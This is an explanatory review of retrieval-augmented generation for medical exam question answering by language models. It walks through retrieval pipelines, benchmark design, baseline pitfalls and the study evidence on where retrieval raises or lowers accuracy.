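# Retrieval augmentation for clinical question answering by language models: reliability gains and failures

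## How a language model answers a clinical question with and without retrieval

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a search program looks through a document collection for short passages relevant to a question before the model answers it, and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. In medicine, the collection usually holds textbooks, clinical guidelines or abstracts of research papers.

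Retrieval addresses two weaknesses of language models. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so they don't reflect later changes to guidelines. Models also hallucinate, meaning they present false or fabricated claims as fact. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, reviewed 143 studies and gave both problems as reasons for using retrieval. They added that answers based on retrieved text can include references to their sources.

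Researchers have mostly tested whether retrieval makes clinical answers more reliable by giving models medical exam questions, with and without retrieved passages, and counting the correct answers. The meaning of that count depends on how the researchers posed the questions, what they searched, and how they scored the answers.

### Four ways to put the question

*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened version of a typical exam question. A seven-year-old boy who has had asthma since he was three and uses a β-agonist inhaler sees his pediatrician for a follow-up visit. His symptoms get worse in spring, and his chest tightens and he becomes short of breath when he plays in his mother's garden. After this patient story, which exam writers call a vignette, the question asks which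 mediator (a signalling molecule of the immune system) an experimental study describes.

With zero-shot prompting, the model receives the vignette and the answer options, with no worked examples. In most of the studies here, "zero-shot" also means that the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, ended their direct prompt with "among A through D, the answer is" and the model filled in the letter. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Liévin and colleagues prompted the reasoning with "Let's think step by step", then used a second prompt to ask for the letter. Either kind of prompt can also include retrieved passages before the question, which makes four conditions in total.

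Liévin and colleagues tested all four combinations on two sets of exam questions, using OpenAI's InstructGPT. Many later studies tested only some of them. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) always asked for written reasoning and varied only the passages. They also call their setting "zero-shot", but they mean only that it has no worked examples. Sultana and colleagues worked mainly with zero-shot prompts and tried chain-of-thought in a few configurations, because written reasoning made a run more than thirty times as long.

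These gaps make results hard to compare. If a study adds retrieved passages and written reasoning together and compares the result with a plain zero-shot answer, readers cannot tell which addition caused the difference. A gain over zero-shot prompting also does not show how retrieval would affect a model that already writes out its reasoning.

### From the vignette to the passages

He and colleagues describe the process as a chain of three functions, y = G(q, S(q, R(q, K))), where q is the question and K is the document collection. The retriever R selects candidate passages from K, the optional reranker S reorders them, and the language model G generates the answer y. If R misses a passage, no later stage can recover it, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

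Retrieval starts with a corpus of texts to search. Sultana and colleagues used 18 textbooks widely read by American medical students, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) had assembled for US exam questions in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. Two physicians checked a sample of 100 questions against these books and found enough evidence to answer 88 of them, so even a perfect search would leave about one question in eight without full support. Xiong and colleagues searched the same textbooks and added 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. They also included 9,330 articles from StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, and the whole of Wikipedia.

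A textbook chapter is too long for the prompt and too broad to match a single question, so developers split the corpus into passages. Xiong and colleagues cut the textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters and kept each PubMed abstract whole. Sultana and colleagues kept each passage within one section of a book and ended it at the end of a sentence. They had first tried cutting at a fixed length regardless of structure, which did about as well as no retrieval. This is likely because a passage that begins halfway through an explanation may not name the disease it explains.

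The oldest way to search these passages is by matching words. BM25, the standard method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. A long passage scores lower than a short one with the same matches, because long passages would otherwise score higher just for containing more words. BM25 works well for drug names and other exact terms.

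Keyword search works badly for patient stories. Jin and colleagues had two doctors read the top 25 paragraphs that a tuned BM25 search returned for each of 100 US exam questions. The paragraphs held complete evidence for 24 questions, partial evidence for 8 and none for 68, although the books cover most such questions. Sometimes each symptom was common, so the search returned scattered descriptions of diseases that each matched part of the story. Other questions asked for a treatment or a mechanism, which requires working out the diagnosis first, and the search found only text about the diagnosis. The asthma question is an example of this second problem. It mentions flowers, a garden and an inhaler, while the passage needed to answer it is about immunology and may mention none of them.

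Embedding search is meant to find relevant passages even when they use different words from the question. A separate embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system computes these vectors once, in advance. When a question comes in, it computes a vector for the question and looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. BM25 can't match "cancer" to "neoplasm", an example from He and colleagues, but a good embedding model gives the two words similar vectors. Some embedding models are made for medicine. Xiong and colleagues tested one of these, MedCPT, which was trained on 255 million clicks in PubMed's search logs.

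Another remedy is query reformulation, in which a language model rewrites the question in the vocabulary of the corpus. Sultana and colleagues instructed the model to drop narrative details that no textbook would contain, keep the clinically meaningful ones, and produce 8 to 12 keywords. The story of the boy in the garden became "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". The system then searched with both this query and the original question.

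Th2 cells, IL-4 and IgE are parts of the allergic immune response, but none appears in the portion of the vignette that Sultana and colleagues print. The question asks for a mediator, and IL-4 is a mediator, so the rewritten query already contains a candidate answer. The search will probably find text that confirms this candidate if it is right, but will return credible textbook passages about the wrong molecule if it is not. Reformulation therefore carries the model's knowledge, including its mistakes, into the search that was meant to correct those mistakes.

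### Merging, reranking and the final prompt

A system that searches both by words and by embeddings ends up with two rankings, and their scores are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only the ranks. A passage earns 1/(60 + rank) from each ranking in which it appears, and its final score is the sum. Suppose, with invented ranks, that the two searches for the asthma question returned these passages:

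| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by embedding | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhaler treatment in children | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| IL-4 and IgE in allergic asthma | 6 | 3 | 1/66 + 1/63 = 0.0310 |
| Seasonal pollen counts | 2 | not found | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The passage on IL-4 gets the highest combined score, although neither search ranked it first, because the constant 60 flattens the differences near the top. A passage at rank 10 scores only 13% less than one at rank 1, so a passage does better by placing fairly well in both lists than by placing first in only one.

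The merged list is still rough, because embedding search compares vectors that the embedding model computed separately for the question and the passage. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and one passage together and scores how well they fit. It can detect, for instance, that a passage about IL-4 concerns eczema and not asthma. Reranking requires one run of the model for every question-passage pair, so it is practical for a shortlist but not for a corpus of a hundred thousand passages. Sultana and colleagues retrieved up to 150 candidates, reranked them and kept the top six, limiting the text given to the language model to 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Xiong and colleagues used no such reranker and gave the language model 32 passages by default. Researchers call the number of passages given to the model k, and the selected passages the top-k.

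The prompt template of Xiong and colleagues tells the model that it is a helpful medical expert and should answer a multiple-choice question "using the relevant documents", thinking step by step before choosing. The passages follow, then the question, then the options. Two features of this wording affect the results. It calls the documents relevant even when the search has failed, and does not tell the model that it may disregard them. It also asks for "a definite answer", which leaves the model no way to say it does not know when it should.

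### The questions that researchers use

Most of the evidence comes from six question sets. Four consist of exam questions and two ask about research papers.

| Question set | Where the questions come from | Answer options | Questions in the usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US part | US medical licensing exam and mock tests | 4 | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams | 4 | 4,183 |
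| MMLU, medical part | Six subjects from a general knowledge test | 4 | 1,089 |
| MedXpertQA, text part | US licensing and specialty board exams | 10 | 2,450 |
| PubMedQA | Titles of research papers | yes, no, maybe | 500 |
| BioASQ, yes/no part | Biomedical experts, working from the literature | yes, no | 618 |

The asthma question comes from MedQA, whose US questions are nearly all patient stories (98 of the 100 that Jin and colleagues sampled). *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collected about 194,000 questions in 21 subjects. These average 13 words, compared with 117 in MedQA. Some require only a fact, while others require a diagnosis or a calculation. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical tests, still includes this mixture. The medical part of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a test of 57 subjects) covers anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional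 medicine, human genetics, college medicine and college biology.

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* because the older exams had become too easy for language models. They noted that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already scored 96% on MedQA, which leaves almost no room for retrieval or anything else to show a gain. They gathered 37,543 questions, removed those that people or models found easy, and had language models reword the rest so that a model could not simply recall them from its training text. In the text part, they raised the number of options to ten, so random guessing scores 10% instead of 25%.

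The questions in the two remaining sets are about research. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of papers, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards, and annotators recorded each answer as yes, no or maybe. In the original test, the model also receives the paper's abstract without its conclusion. Researchers who study retrieval remove the abstract so the system has to find it. They often call this version PubMedQA\*, and both *MedCite* (2025) and *SEMA-RAG* (2026) use it. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team of European experts write the BioASQ questions from their own work and answer them from passages they select in PubMed. Many of these questions have little to do with patient care; one asks whether CpG islands, a feature of DNA, coincide with the sites where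 transcription starts.

What a search can achieve depends on whether a question comes from an exam or a paper. Each PubMedQA question has one abstract that contains the answer, so a search of PubMed has a definite target. An exam question has no such document. It requires knowledge spread over many books, much of which a model will have absorbed in training, and reasoning that may not be spelled out in any passage. However, the paper-based sets reward a system for agreeing with the source paper, even if larger trials disagree. The keyed answer to the statin question, for example, is "yes" because one hospital's study of about 220 patients came to that conclusion.

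Scores also depend on whether the search query includes the answer options. In their first experiments on MedQA, Jin and colleagues sent the search engine the question together with each option in turn, and Liévin and colleagues also used the options in their search. For the asthma question, this would mean searching for the right molecule by name, along with several wrong ones. A doctor with a patient has no such list, so Xiong and colleagues searched with the question alone and showed the model the options only when it had to answer. Scores from searches that include the options probably overstate how well retrieval would work in practice, at least for questions where the main difficulty in finding the evidence is naming the answer.

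### Counting the answers that change

Studies usually report the effect of retrieval as the difference between a model's accuracy with and without it. Because both conditions use the same questions, comparing the two answers to each question gives more information. Of n questions, let b be the number that the model answers wrongly without retrieval and correctly with it (corrected errors), and let c be the number that it answers correctly without retrieval and wrongly with it (introduced errors). Questions answered correctly in both conditions, or wrongly in both, do not affect the difference, so the net gain in accuracy is (b − c)/n.

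McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce. If retrieval made no systematic difference, a changed answer would be as likely to get better as to get worse. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level.

Take three invented systems, each tested on 1,000 questions:

| System | Corrected (b) | Introduced (c) | Net gain | Test statistic |
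|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 2 points | 400/60 = 6.7 |
| B | 160 | 140 | 2 points | 400/300 = 1.3 |
| C | 300 | 200 | 10 points | 10,000/500 = 20 |

Systems A and B both had a net gain of 2 points, but that figure hides a difference between them. In A, retrieval changed the outcome for 60 questions, mostly for the better. In B, it changed the outcome for 300, and the small surplus of corrections could easily be due to chance. Retrieval can also do harm when the net gain is statistically significant, as in System C, where it made 200 correct answers wrong.

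Such numbers are plausible. Sultana and colleagues report that retrieval gained 4.95 points with zero-shot prompting (p = 0.00027). By this formula, those results correspond to roughly 180 corrected errors and 120 introduced ones among 1,273 questions.

Some introduced errors have causes other than a bad passage. Models are sensitive to the wording and length of a prompt, so some answers would probably change even if the added text were harmless filler. If the model's output is partly random, some would change even with the same prompt. Xiong and colleagues used a setting that removes most of this randomness, but b and c still measure what happens when the prompt changes, and only reading the passages can show why.

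Researchers disagree about what to conclude from comparing models with and without retrieval. Some, including Xiong and colleagues, think retrieval should be standard in medical question answering because a model is safer when it reasons over trusted text than when it relies on facts it has stored. Skeptics reply that a capable model already holds most of what a textbook passage could add, so retrieval helps little and sometimes distracts the model. Others object to using multiple-choice exams for the comparison, because choosing the option marked correct is a poor measure of whether an answer would be safe for a patient.

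## The case for retrieval: higher scores, most of all for weaker models

Supporters of retrieval cite two problems besides outdated knowledge and fabricated claims. A model's training text covers some specialties thinly, and an answer from memory doesn't show where its claims came from. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) both list this lack of transparency among the problems that retrieval should solve.

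A document collection is much easier to update than a model. If a cardiology society changes its advice on blood thinners, a hospital can replace the old guideline, and the next search can find the new one. Soong, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Improving accuracy of GPT-3/4 results on biomedical data*, point out that developers can add a document to the corpus without retraining the model, while training a new model on specialist literature is expensive.

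Readers can also check a retrieved passage. A doctor who doubts a recommended dose can open the cited guideline, which isn't possible when the model recalled the dose from training. In a 2026 scoping review, Wu gives traceability and verifiability as reasons for the growing use of retrieval in health care. Many proponents also expect retrieval to reduce fabrications, and *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026) cites studies that found it did.

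None of these arguments depends on exam scores. An answer that cites a current guideline could be worth having even if retrieval did not make answers correct more often. But the claim that retrieval improves accuracy needs evidence that models answer more questions correctly with it than without it.

### Fourteen models on cardiology board questions

In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions from the American College of Cardiology's self-assessment program, which doctors use to prepare for board certification. The questions are behind a paywall, and the researchers searched Google for the first ten words of each one to check that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training.

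Their corpus held 14 textbooks, mostly companions to *Braunwald's Heart Disease*, and 109 guidelines and consensus statements from the American and European cardiology societies. They split these into passages of up to 500 tokens, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 20%. Splitting by length had failed for Sultana and colleagues, but the overlap may have kept more explanations whole here. Each model rewrote the question as a search query and received up to 15 passages.

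All 14 models scored higher with retrieval. The table shows seven of them; the "without" figures for the last three are calculated from the gains the study reports.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | no |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | no |
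| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | yes |
| Cohere Command | 32.3% | 50.6% | 18.3 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | yes |

Nine of the 14 gains were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The other five may still be real. GPT-4o's gain of 4 points is about 18 more correct answers. By McNemar's formula, a net gain of 18 is significant only if retrieval changed whether the model answered correctly on fewer than about 85 questions, even before the correction. A test of 449 questions is too small to show reliably whether gains of this size are real.

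Tarabanis and colleagues see the results as good news for hospitals that want to keep patient data on site by running a small model on their own computers. Retrieval raised Mistral Large 2, a model that anyone can download, to the level of the question bank's human users, who average 78%. Small models still lagged behind large ones, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 29 points lower with retrieved passages than DeepSeek R1 did without them.

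The Llama result also needs a closer look, because without retrieval the model tended to answer "A" whatever the question. A model that always picks "A" is right only as often as "A" is the correct option, so its score doesn't measure what it knows. The habit disappeared with retrieval, so part of the 32.6-point gain may come from fixing it rather than from the cardiology information in the retrieved text. Any long stretch of medical text might have broken the habit, even text about another disease. Shuffling the answer options or adding passages on an unrelated topic would have helped separate the two effects.

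The two conditions differed in other ways. The baseline prompt told the models to give the letter first and then explain it. The retrieval condition used its own prompt template and had each model work on the question once to write a query before answering. Tarabanis and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between models may reflect how well each one wrote its queries.

They also tested OpenEvidence, a commercial service that answers clinicians' questions from retrieved literature. It scored 81.3%, about the same as GPT-4o without retrieval. So a purpose-built retrieval product does not necessarily beat a good general model on this kind of question, although OpenEvidence searched its own sources, not the 123 documents.

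### What an odds ratio of 1.35 means

Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) pooled comparisons between language models with retrieval and the same kind of system without it on clinical tasks. Their meta-analysis, *Improving large language model applications in biomedicine with retrieval-augmented generation*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

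An odds ratio of 1.35 means a 35% rise in the odds of a correct answer, which is different from a 35% rise in accuracy. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A model with 60% accuracy has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 2.025, which converts back to an accuracy of 2.025/3.025, or about 67%. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9, which become 12.15, for an accuracy of about 92%.

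| Accuracy without retrieval | With retrieval, at 1.35 | At 1.19 to 1.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 64.1% to 69.7% |
| 75% | 80.2% | 78.1% to 82.1% |
| 90% | 92.4% | 91.5% to 93.2% |

The same odds ratio therefore adds 7 points to a weak model's score and 2 to a strong one's. This explains some of the pattern in the cardiology study, since a model that is already right nine times in ten has little left to gain. But the weaker models gained more even on the odds scale, which allows for that ceiling, with odds ratios of about 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.1 for DeepSeek R1.

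A small gain for a strong model can remove a larger share of its errors than a bigger gain does for a weaker model. Going from 90% to 92.4% removes about a quarter of the errors, while going from 60% to 66.9% removes about a sixth.

The pooled figure is less useful for predicting any one system's results, because the pooled studies did not all use the same tasks and measures. In one of them, people rated answers from Almanac, a system that draws on curated guidelines and treatment recommendations, on six measures instead of counting correct multiple-choice answers. Wu warns that evaluation methods in this field vary enough to limit comparison across studies. The confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53 also describes uncertainty about the average effect. If the true effect differs from one task to another, a hospital that builds its own system could easily see a result outside that range.

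### Filtering the textbooks

Proponents also argue that poor results often come from poor searches, and that better engineering produces larger gains. An early example is LLM-AMT, which Wang, Ma and Chen built on 51 textbooks, 18 in English and 33 in Chinese (*Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Biomedical Question Answering*, 2023).

The system first has GPT-3.5 rewrite the question in medical terms, so that "high blood cell count" becomes "leukocytosis". GPT-3.5 then writes out its reasoning about the question without any sources, and the system adds this draft to the search query to supply more terms. A word-based search and an embedding search each return 32 passages, and a reranker keeps the best 32 of the merged list. GPT-3.5 then discards off-topic passages, the system cuts the rest into segments of up to about 80 words, and GPT-3.5 keeps only the segments it classifies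 as useful for the question.

Wang and colleagues had no human judgments with which to train the search models, so they built training data from questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong on its own. They added one passage at a time and counted a passage as helpful if the answer became right. The method is cheap, but it also counts passages that happened to turn a wrong guess into a right one.

On MedQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 51.3% to 67.9% and GPT-4 from 81.7% to 88.1%. The paper breaks down the GPT-3.5 gain:

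| System | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 51.3% |
| with textbook search | 58.6% |
| with the search models trained on corrected errors | 61.2% |
| and rewritten, expanded queries | 64.1% |
| and the two-stage filter | 67.9% |

The query and filter steps, which decide what to search for and what to discard, added nearly 7 points. The choice of corpus mattered too. With Wikipedia in place of the textbooks, GPT-3.5 reached only 54.2%, and GPT-4 did no better than it had without retrieval (81.5% against 81.7%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned Wikipedia's content in training.

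They also ran a harder test, in which the system answered 100 MedQA questions without seeing the options and medical professionals graded the replies. Wrong answers fell from 49 to 33, and fully correct answers rose from 27 to 36. This supports the proponents' case because a model can't gain here by recognizing the right option in a list.

The weakest model in the study, Meta's small LLaMA-2-13B, gained 10.8 points on MedQA from retrieval, while GPT-3.5 gained 16.6. LLaMA-2-13B's odds of answering correctly rose by a factor of 1.6, about the same as GPT-4's (1.7) and less than GPT-3.5's (2.0). To benefit from retrieval, a model must lack some of the knowledge it needs and read well enough to use the retrieved passage.

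### Searching more than once

A single search fails when the question doesn't name the thing it is about. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with i-MedRAG, which lets the model ask its own questions before answering the exam question. In each round, the model writes several queries, an ordinary retrieval system answers each one, and the model reads the answers before writing the next round. Its final answer draws on the collected questions and answers.

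One MedQA question describes a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears a week after chemotherapy, and asks how the unnamed drug works against the cancer. With chain-of-thought prompting alone, GPT-3.5 chose free radicals, which are linked to hearing loss but are not the drug's main action. With a single search, it found nothing about the drug and said it could not determine the answer. With i-MedRAG, its first two queries, on the drug's mechanism and side effects, produced little of use. It then asked which bladder cancer drug causes hearing loss, and the answer was cisplatin. Its fourth query, on how cisplatin works, led it to the correct option, cross-linking of DNA.

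On MedQA as a whole, GPT-3.5 scored 65.04% with chain-of-thought prompting, 66.61% with a single search and 69.68% with i-MedRAG. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.73%, 66.54% and 73.61% respectively. On the medical part of MMLU, where the questions are simpler, i-MedRAG's follow-up queries raised each model's score by only 0.37 points over a single search, and accuracy levelled off or fell after one or two rounds of queries.

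The cost grows in proportion to the number of queries. The extra rounds also give the model more chances to reason, whether or not it retrieves documents. Xiong and colleagues compared i-MedRAG with chain-of-thought prompting and single-search retrieval, but not with a model that generates the same follow-up questions and answers them without retrieval. Their result shows that the whole procedure works on MedQA, but not how much of the gain comes from the textbooks.

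### Relevant and irrelevant context in radiology

In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested a multi-step system on a much wider range of models, 25 in all, using 104 text-only radiology questions. For each question, one language model extracted the key findings, and a set of search modules looked up every answer option on Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site. GPT-4o-mini helped turn the results into a report with evidence for and against each option, and the model under test read this report before answering.

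Average accuracy was 67% with zero-shot prompting, 69% with a single search and 75% with the multi-step system. Small and mid-sized models gained the most. Qwen 2.5-7B rose from 55% to 71% and Mistral Large from 72% to 81%. The gain for the six largest models was not statistically significant. The abstract gives this gain as below 2%, but the average calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers is about 3 points. Among these models, GPT-5 rose from 82% to 88% and DeepSeek R1 fell from 82% to 80%.

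A radiologist also judged whether the retrieved context was relevant, failing any that contained incorrect or off-topic content. Only 48 of the 104 reports (46%) met this strict standard. On average, the models answered correctly despite irrelevant context in 37.4% of all cases, which is about half of their correct answers. A correct answer from a retrieval system is therefore poor evidence that the system found the right text.

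Still, the gains seem to depend on relevant text. On the 48 questions with relevant context, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, it rose only from about 66% to 69%, as calculated from the published averages. Without retrieval, the models scored about the same on both groups, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

Retrieval introduced errors here too. On average, the multi-step system corrected 14.3% of all answers, but net accuracy rose by only about 7.5 points, so it must have made nearly 7% of them wrong. For DeepSeek R1, it corrected six errors and introduced eight. In about 9% of all cases, the models answered incorrectly despite having relevant context, which Wind and colleagues call a hallucination.

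The radiologist then answered the 104 questions, getting 53 right unaided and 71 with the retrieved reports. The reports evidently contained information an expert could use, although some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time.

Two features of the design probably make the small models look better than they are. The report came from a pipeline that used Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini, so a 7-billion-parameter model was using the output of stronger ones. The system also searched for each answer option by name, which makes the evidence easier to find. The average time per question rose from 54 to 324 seconds. For Qwen 3-235B, it rose from 97 to 1,703 seconds, with one more correct answer out of 104.

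On a second set of 65 board-exam questions from Munich, average accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, and 74% of the reports were relevant. Wind and colleagues think the more standard wording of exam questions made the right pages easier to find. Small models were the only group to improve significantly on this set.

### Borrowed baselines and tailored documents

The size of a reported gain depends on the baseline. The main table in the i-MedRAG paper lists the system's 69.68% on MedQA beside 50.82% for GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting, a difference of almost 19 points. Xiong and colleagues took the lower figure from another team's 2023 paper. Their own measurement, in the next table, was 65.04%, the same score as in their MIRAGE benchmark. Against that baseline the gain is 4.6 points, so about three quarters of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of baseline. They use their own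 figure when they calculate gains, but a reader who looks only at the main table would overestimate the improvement.

Scores borrowed from another team mislead because that team may have used a different prompt, a different way of extracting the answer or a different version of the model. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025), the July and October releases of Claude 3.5 scored 5.5 points apart on the same questions.

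The LLM-AMT result has a related weakness. Its starting score of 51.3% is close to the borrowed 50.82%, and its retrieval prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step. LLM-AMT's final score of 67.9% is 16.6 points above its starting score, but only about 3 points above the 65.04% that GPT-3.5 reached by reasoning without documents. This second comparison is rough because it also uses a borrowed baseline. The gains within the retrieval system, from 58.6% to 67.9%, are safer evidence because every step already used retrieval.

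The choice of documents can also inflate a gain. Moëll and colleagues added retrieval to Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the Swedish exam for doctors, and its accuracy rose from 52.15% to 65.57%. They advise caution about this result because they made the benchmark themselves, so they knew the questions and could supply documents to match. In their view, the experiment shows only that added context can help a model answer specific questions, not that retrieval improves its medical understanding or makes it safe to use.

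Gemini's starting score of 52% is also oddly low for a model that ranked near the top of general leaderboards. GPT-4o scored 83% on the same exam, and OpenAI's o3 scored 88%. The benchmark marks an answer wrong if it departs from the required format, for instance by leaving out the option's letter. If Gemini lost points that way, the retrieved text may have changed how it wrote its answers as well as what it knew, as probably happened with Llama's preference for "A". Counting malformed answers separately with and without retrieval would show how much of the 13-point gain comes from medical knowledge. Having someone who had not seen the questions choose the documents would remove the doubt about how they were selected.

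## The case against retrieval by default: little gain and added distraction

Skeptics accept that retrieval has raised some models' exam scores, but they object to making it standard in every medical system. They argue that capable models already contain much of the relevant knowledge, that retrieved text may distract them, and that exam questions mostly test the ability to put a patient's findings together, which a textbook passage can't replace.

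### What a textbook can add

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question about a 45-year-old mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are contracted. The best treatment is atropine with pralidoxime, the antidotes to organophosphate pesticides. A toxicology chapter would list both drugs, but the vignette never mentions a pesticide. A model has to infer the poisoning before it can use the chapter, and one that can probably knows the antidotes already.

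To estimate how common reasoning questions are, Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier on MedXpertQA, where experts had labelled each question as mainly reasoning or mainly knowledge. The classifier put 65% of MedQA's US questions in the reasoning group, but only 12% of the MMLU questions on health and biology, 8.5% of MedMCQA and 4% of PubMedQA. The claim that exams test reasoning therefore fits MedQA much better than exam questions in general. The labels are also rough. The classifier matched the experts' labels 81% of the time, compared with 79% for another expert and 72% for a formula that used only the length of the question.

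Some evidence favors retrieval. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored models separately on knowledge and reasoning, and on most medical benchmarks accuracy tracked the knowledge score more closely. If models fail mainly because they lack facts, retrieval should help them.

Thapa and colleagues argue that systems cannot easily offload clinical reasoning to retrieval, but one of their experiments suggests that this depends on what the search returns. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two similar solved questions, with their reasoning, instead of textbook passages. Its accuracy on reasoning-heavy questions rose from 36.0% to as much as 43.5%, compared with 40.7% for chain-of-thought prompting alone.

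The skeptics have a better argument when they say that strong models already know most of the facts they would look up. In the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 94.8% of MedQA's 440 knowledge-heavy questions without any documents, missing about 23. If retrieval could fix only failures of recall, a perfect textbook search would raise its score on all 1,273 questions by at most 1.8 percentage points. GPT-4o could gain at most about 3 points.

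Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *CLEAR* with a system that answers each question from the model's own knowledge, from a local collection and from a web search, then weighs the answers against each other. Where the model's own knowledge already gave strong results, more retrieval did not consistently help. They cite an analysis in which a model's knowledge conflicted with the retrieved evidence in 19.2% of cases. The evidence was right in 52.6% of those conflicts and the model in 47.4%. Always following the evidence would therefore gain only about 1 percentage point over always following the model (19.2% × 5.2%).

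### The arithmetic of distraction

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured distraction on general questions, not medical ones. A model with 7 billion parameters could answer 18.5% of the questions without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval raised its accuracy on the other 81.5% by 8.0 points, but lowered its accuracy on the ones it knew by 51.2 points. The net effect was a loss:

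0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

Even when given the correct source passage (oracle retrieval), the model lost 41.6 points on questions it could already answer, though its net gain was 4.2 points. In smaller models, the correct passage was not significantly less harmful than ordinary search results.

Accuracy on the known questions started at 100%, so it could only fall. The study also required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words may have counted as a loss. Still, the formula shows that losses on known questions can cancel out a gain on unfamiliar ones, and that these losses count for more when the model already knows more of the answers.

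### Medical training or retrieval at 4 billion parameters

A developer can try to improve a small model's answers to medical questions by giving it documents or by switching to a version with medical training. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared the two options on all 1,273 US MedQA test questions. The general model was Google's Gemma 3, and the medical one was MedGemma, which Google built by training Gemma 3 further on medical text and images. Both have 4 billion parameters and ran in a compressed format that suits an ordinary computer.

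Each model answered every question three times with retrieval and three times without, and the majority answer counted. The corpus consisted of the explanations that accompany MedMCQA's training questions, without the questions or answer options. Buskila searched it using the MedQA question and all four options, discarded weak matches and gave the model up to three passages, with a warning that they might not be relevant.

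| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Corrected errors | Introduced errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | 156 | 145 | 0.56 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | 124 | 148 | 0.16 |

Switching from Gemma to MedGemma without retrieval raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. The switch corrected 231 answers and introduced 144 errors, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Neither of the two changes from adding retrieval was statistically significant.

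Based on the paired counts, the 95% confidence interval for retrieval's effect is about −1.8 to +3.5 points for Gemma and −4.4 to +0.7 for MedGemma. Retrieval in this form could still have helped Gemma a little, but a gain as large as the one from medical training is very unlikely. Buskila concludes that retrieval was "not actively harmful here", although the interval for MedGemma does not rule out a moderate loss.

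Buskila offers four possible explanations and says that the experiment cannot rule any of them out:

- MedQA questions require the model to integrate findings, so even a relevant passage may not shorten the reasoning.
- The exam explanations cover many topics but are not authoritative, and may dilute what the model knows.
- A model with 4 billion parameters may not be able to absorb three new passages while it solves the problem.
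- MedGemma has probably learned most of this material already, and a passage that conflicts with its knowledge may interfere.

The last explanation can't account for Gemma, which had no special medical training and gained almost nothing. The third explanation is hard to reconcile with the cardiology study, in which the smallest models gained the most, although part of those gains may have come from fixing their answer habits.

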